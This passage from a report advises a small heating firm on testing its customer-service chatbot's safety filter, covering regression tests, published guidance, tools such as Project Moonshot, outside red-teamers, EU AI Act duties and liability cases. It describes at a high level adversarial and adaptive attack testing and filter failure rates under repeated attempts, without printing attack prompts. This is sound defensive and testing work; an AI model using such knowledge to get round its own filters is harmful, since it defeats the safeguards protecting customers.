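| The chatbot gains a new power, such as issuing refunds | All cases, plus new ones for the new harms |
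| A customer reports a bad answer | That question and several like it |
| No known change for three months | 50 cases, mostly about gas |

Even a small edit to the system prompt justifies rerunning every test, because correcting one kind of failure can cause another. After Pellow's fix, for example, the model refused eight look-alikes that it had not refused before. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that nothing has got worse, among the defences against harmful fine-tuning.

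The routine check of 50 cases can catch a large change but may miss a small one. If an unannounced update raised the failure rate to 10%, the check would almost certainly find at least one failure. If the rate rose to 2%, the chance of finding one would be about 64%. Pellow should also ask the platform to keep it on a fixed model version, or at least to announce changes in advance.

### Published guidance

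The starter kit is the most useful official guide for a firm like Pellow, because it covers the whole product and gives prompt counts, pass marks and reasons to retest. But it is more than 100 pages long and is written for developers, testing teams and compliance staff, none of whom Pellow employs. A small firm could begin with the parts on setting thresholds and choosing test prompts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is written for the companies that build the most advanced models. It has five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, collect evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A small firm can borrow the first step, which turns a rule about users into a requirement for the product. For example, "Customers may not obtain other people's addresses" becomes "the chatbot must prevent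 customers from obtaining other people's addresses", and the firm notes who might try to get them. The institute also offers a template of questions, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. All of this guidance concerns deliberate misuse, so a firm that followed only these principles could overlook the customer who asks an honest question and gets a dangerous answer.

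The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers guidance, mainly for technical staff, on choosing, running and reporting automated tests. NIST considers such tests particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. Running them does save these resources, but no ready-made benchmark contains Pellow's warranty terms. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what Pellow needs, because it sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. A third NIST publication applies more advanced statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, but a firm with 100 cases can manage with the simpler methods above.

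The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, doesn't cover red-teaming, building one's own tests or interpreting the results. Those limits may be sensible for specialists who have other guidance, but they exclude most of Pellow's problem.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, maintains a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the list as a source of practical vocabulary and types of mitigation. It can help a firm name harms in the first step, especially those caused by attackers, but Pellow can't use it to find out how often its own chatbot fails.

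The G7 toolkit for small deployers advises them to monitor a customer-service chatbot's answers and contact its developer if they are often wrong. It also refers them to a Canadian standard on the ethical use of AI for organisations with fewer than 500 employees. Monitoring would help Pellow after launch, but the toolkit doesn't explain how to test a fix beforehand.

### Free tools

For 100 or 300 cases, a spreadsheet is enough. It needs columns for the question, the expected result, the two answers and the two scores.

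Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, runs many of the tests in Singapore's starter kit. Its ready-made tests cover false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through a data disclosure test. The user connects the app, chooses the number of prompts and supplies an access key for a judge model, in this case GPT-4o. The toolkit is free, but using the judge model usually costs money. Pellow's freelancer could probably set this up in an afternoon.

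Moonshot reports an overall grade from A to E along with detailed results. An A could reassure Pellow about common kinds of harmful content, but the detailed results matter more, because one dangerous answer about gas may be worse than twenty mildly rude ones. Because the ready-made prompts are public, Pellow could use Moonshot as a quick first check and save its own held-out cases for the decision.

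Some free tools also run adaptive tests, in which the tool rewrites its prompts in response to the chatbot's answers. Prism Eval, a testing company, has released the one it used on Changi Airport's customer chatbot. If the freelancer runs it and finds no problems, they may have set it up poorly.

### When to bring in outside testers

Pellow's engineers are better judges of boiler advice than most AI testers, so an outside firm would add little to the gas and warranty scores. Outsiders are more useful where staff lack the skill to find a failure. If Pellow reconnects the chatbot to customers' addresses or lets it issue refunds, it will need testers who can imitate a determined attacker.

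Advai, a British testing company, tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspected scams sent over WhatsApp. IMDA reports that Advai began with a quick check using public collections of attacks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another. It then wrote 386 prompts that imitated the doctored content and scam messages CheckMate receives. The public collections gave broad coverage, but the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. CheckMate took part through a national pilot programme, and a small firm elsewhere may have to pay for comparable work.

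Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* argues that outside testing can reveal blind spots and build trust. Resaro sells such tests, but the point about blind spots is fair, since the person who wrote a chatbot's instructions tends to test the situations those instructions were written for. A cheaper option for a low-risk chatbot is to ask a few customers, or staff from a neighbouring business, to use it for half an hour and write down anything odd.

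A firm most needs outside testing when a single failure could cause irreversible harm and it cannot keep the model out of the decision. A test of 100 cases is too small to show whether that risk is acceptable, and an outside tester's 1,000 cases may also be too few. Unless Pellow can pay for a test large enough to meet its limit, it should leave those questions to its engineers.

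## Who should test, and what may be claimed afterwards

Pellow's full test takes about four working days, and much of that time goes into learning the behaviour of a filter that many other firms also use. If 2,000 small firms each ran the full test, they would spend 64,000 hours in total. If the platform instead spent 1,000 hours attacking the filter and shared the results, each firm could run just the small test, which takes 11.5 hours. The firms would then spend 23,000 hours, or 24,000 including the platform's work. That saving depends on the platform testing honestly and on each firm still checking the parts the platform can't see.

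### The deployer, the supplier or a shared service

Burt and colleagues put the responsibility on the organisation that uses the AI. They argue that legal risk usually comes from context, such as misleading advice in a particular field, and that testing should cover how a model behaves when people use it as intended. Only Pellow knows its warranty terms and its customers, and the combination of manuals, instructions and filter did not exist until the freelancer connected them. NHS North East London takes the same view when it tells every practice to assess its own AI receptionist. Pellow must therefore do some of the testing, but it can't do all of it, because a boiler engineer can't imitate a determined attacker.

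The EU AI Act gives most of the testing of high-risk systems to their providers, who will also have to state in the instructions what accuracy users can expect. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. It does not require them to test the system before using it. This division makes economic sense. An adaptive test that costs €50,000 works out at €10 per customer for a provider with 5,000 customers, and the provider is also the one that can fix what the test finds. But a provider chooses its own prompts and can stop testing when the results look good.

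A shared testing service would have less reason to rate the product too favourably. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, written for the G7, notes that small firms often can't spread the cost of AI over large sales, and that business associations can pool resources for them. The blueprint is about AI adoption, but the same reasoning applies to testing. A heating trade association could write 500 gas-safety questions once, keep them private, and have engineers score the answers of any member's chatbot. Singapore's national pilot, which paired the scam-checking service CheckMate with an outside tester, is a small working example.

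The EU is also setting up regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which firms can test new AI systems before launch. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2027 and gives small firms priority in any sandbox at EU level. These programmes are for firms developing new systems, so a firm that has only switched on a filter would probably get little from them.

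Shared testing can itself create false assurance. Emma, the AI receptionist, had passed official assessments that did not cover the transfer settings each surgery chose. A trade association's certificate for a filter could mislead Pellow in the same way.

The supplier should therefore run the adaptive tests, and the deployer should test its own documents, instructions and settings. A shared body would be most useful for repeating suppliers' tests on the most widely used products, since it could have the necessary skill and no interest in sales. If the supplier won't test, a small deployer can't make up for the missing tests and should narrow the service, as Pellow did with gas.

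### The cost to small firms

Pellow's freelancer spent two days building the chatbot. A legal duty to run the full test would triple the labour in the project, and even the small test would add more than 70%. Some firms would decide not to build a chatbot, and others would buy a finished product from a large vendor, which would not necessarily be safer.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 amendments mainly gave more time. The European Union has accepted part of this criticism. The amending regulation describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected, and it relaxes the duty to train staff about AI because that duty was particularly burdensome for smaller firms. Employers must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure any particular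 level of it.

The European Commission puts the added cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain kinds of high-risk AI, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Pellow's full test would cost €1,600 in staff time at an assumed €50 an hour, or 4–7% of the Commission's estimate. The two figures cover different work, since a high-risk provider also needs technical documentation and a quality management system. But the comparison suggests that a modest test need not be the main expense in meeting a safety duty.

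The other worry is that firms will fill in forms instead of making anything safer. The closest precedent is Cyber Essentials, the UK government's security certificate, which covers five basic controls, including firewalls and software updates, and costs a small firm a few hundred pounds a year. A firm earns the basic certificate by completing a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's computers. The government reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference arises because careful firms are more likely to apply, but the scheme shows that a small firm can afford to meet a basic standard. Most firms still don't take part. Assessors issue tens of thousands of certificates a year, and the UK has more than a million employers.

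A questionnaire works fairly well for software updates, because an update that closes a hole closes it in every firm. A filter's effect varies with the model, the documents and the customers, so a firm's answer to "Do you have a filter?" would show almost nothing about safety. A testing duty should instead require firms to report how many cases they ran, when they ran them and how many failed. It should apply only where a failure could injure someone or do irreversible harm. That would exempt most small firms' chatbots but still cover one that answers questions about gas.

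### The law in December 2026

The AI Act would apply to Pellow if it offered its chatbot to customers in the EU. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, so the Act now takes effect in these stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build on them |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious |
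| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

Pellow's chatbot is probably not high-risk, because it isn't part of a boiler and doesn't decide anything important about a person. If it isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require Pellow to test a safety fix, now or in 2028.

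#### When a deployer becomes a provider

Pellow runs somebody else's model, but it is probably the provider of its own chatbot under EU law. The Act's definition of a provider includes a firm that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house for its own use. They also treat a firm as a provider if it modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and runs it under its own name. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

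The threshold of one-third of the original training compute therefore determines only whether fine-tuning makes Pellow the provider of a *model*. Pellow can be far below it and still be the provider of a *system*.

For an ordinary chatbot, that status brings light duties. Pellow must tell customers they are talking to an AI, and it may have to ensure that its generated text carries a machine-readable mark. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that a firm may rely on marking built into the model but must still demonstrate that it works. EU guidance thus already expects a small firm to check one feature it bought, although this feature has little to do with safety.

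The consequences are much greater for a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If Pellow began using its chatbot to rank job applicants, the third condition would apply from December 2027.

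The original provider must then help the new provider, and since the 2026 amendments this explicitly includes sharing "known limitations and failure modes". A small firm would benefit greatly from this information, but the supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying, perhaps in a single sentence in the terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

#### What counts as an adequate safeguard

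For most harms, the Act doesn't define how good a filter must be. The new ban on intimate images and child abuse material comes closest to setting a standard. A system that could foreseeably produce such material is lawful only if its provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's examples include refusal training, prompt design, guardrails and content filters. It considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

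This standard applies to one narrow kind of harm, and courts have yet to interpret it, but it would be sensible to apply it to any cheap fix. A provider can't meet it just by switching on a filter, and would struggle to meet it with a static test alone.

#### Relief for small firms

Small providers of high-risk systems may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and run a simpler quality management system. When authorities set fines, they must consider a small firm's economic viability. The amendments extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which could be sixty times Pellow's size. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes them as firms with fewer than 750 employees and with turnover or assets below set limits.

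The relief reduces paperwork but not the required level of protection. A small provider may still struggle to know how much testing is enough. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared. That standard covers quality management, which concerns how a firm organises its work rather than how often its product fails.

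#### Responsibility for a chatbot's statements

A firm with no duty to test can still be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the airline's website had the correct rule. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

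The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning would closely fit Pellow's warranty answers. A link to the written terms may help customers notice a mistake, though the Air Canada case suggests it won't necessarily protect the firm. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A dated test record could help a firm argue that it had taken reasonable care, though it wouldn't correct a wrong answer.

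Two US states have barred a similar defence by statute. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, a business accused of breaking consumer-protection rules can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement at issue. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants in California can still raise other defences, including that the AI did not cause the harm.

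#### Overstated claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies that overstated what their AI could do. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and that its model had been trained only on academic writing. Under the 2025 settlement, Workado may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

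Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Workado case resembles the problem with filter figures because a rate can be accurate for one kind of text and badly wrong for another. If Pellow repeats the platform's 96% to its own customers, it is making a claim about its own chatbot based on someone else's test, which didn't cover that chatbot.

### What a supplier should hand over with a fix

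According to the European Commission, model makers must already give firms that build on their models documentation covering intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical integration and training data. A buyer could read all of that without learning how often a safeguard fails. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is closer to what a buyer needs, because it includes questions about whether organisations use independent red-teaming and what caveats apply to their risk measurements. But those questions concern an organisation's general practices, and Pellow needs figures for one filter.

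A single page would be enough. In this invented example, the platform describes the filter it sells to Pellow:

| Item | What the supplier states |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Filter 3.2 on its strict setting, with the platform's May 2026 model behind it |
| Cases | 500 harmful requests in English, written after work on the filter had finished, and 2,000 ordinary customer questions |
| Failures, one try each | 30 of 500 with the filter on, 100 of 500 with it off |
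| Failures, up to ten tries each | 175 of 500 with the filter on |
| Over-refusal | 40 of 2,000 ordinary questions blocked |
| Known gaps | Not tested with retrieved documents, in other languages or in conversations of more than ten messages |
| Expiry | Any change to the filter or the model, and in any case 31 March 2027 |

Pellow could use this page straight away. A 2% over-refusal rate means about 200 blocked messages in a busy fortnight, so the owner can judge whether the office will cope. The first known gap is serious for Pellow because its chatbot retrieves pages from manuals, so the freelancer knows what to test first. The expiry date matters because new attacks appear even when the filter and model stay the same.

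Suppliers have two reasonable objections. The first is that a list of gaps could help attackers. A supplier can reduce that risk by naming the kind of gap without publishing the prompts, or by giving details only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. The second, which is harder to answer, is that a supplier that admits to 175 failures in 500 will look worse than a rival that advertises "stops 96%", even if the rival's filter is weaker. No supplier gains much by disclosing first, which is the best reason for regulators or large buyers to require the same page from every supplier.

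A contract can make such a page binding. For high-risk systems, the AI Act Service Desk's text requires a written agreement specifying what information and technical access suppliers of models, tools and components will provide. It also allows the EU's AI Office to publish free template contract terms. The requirement for a written agreement doesn't cover Pellow's chatbot, and a firm of twelve people can seldom renegotiate a large platform's terms. The firm can still compare platforms before signing and prefer one that commits to give notice before changing the model or filter.

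### What Pellow may claim

"Protected by guardrails" is true of any chatbot with a filter switched on, however much the filter misses. A bounded statement gives the reader something to check. Pellow's might read:

> We tested this chatbot on 16 November 2026 with model version 5.1, instructions version 4 and the filter set to strict. If a message mentions gas, carbon monoxide or safety devices, the customer gets a fixed reply and our phone number. In a test of 100 gas and safety questions, this rule caught 96. The model answered 4 of 100 warranty questions wrongly, so its error rate on similar questions could be as high as 9%. We have not tested the chatbot against determined attacks or in languages other than English. These results no longer apply if the model, instructions, filter or documents change.

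The statement leaves out two results from the earlier test. The first is that the model gave no dangerous answers to the 100 gas questions. Quoting this would encourage readers to assume that the chatbot is safe to ask about gas, but the owner has decided that it shouldn't answer gas questions at all. The second is the 9% refusal rate for harmless look-alikes, which is out of date because the freelancer measured it before adding the handover rule. Pellow would have to rerun those 100 cases before publishing a figure.

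This version is for staff, business customers such as landlords, and anyone who asks for evidence. A customer with a cold house needs a shorter one: "This assistant is an AI and can get warranty details wrong. Please check the written terms. If you smell gas, call the emergency number now." The short version contains no claim about safety and includes what to do when the chatbot can't help.

Insurers may also ask about safeguards, and a firm can lose its cover over a wrong answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers alleged that this protected only the firewall, not the servers, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm that called its chatbot "protected" on a similar form could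 face the same dispute, whereas the bounded statement would give the insurer accurate information.

Some policies may not cover a chatbot's mistakes in any case. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Pellow should ask its broker whether its policy has such a clause, because an injury caused by bad advice about a boiler is the claim it could least afford to pay itself.
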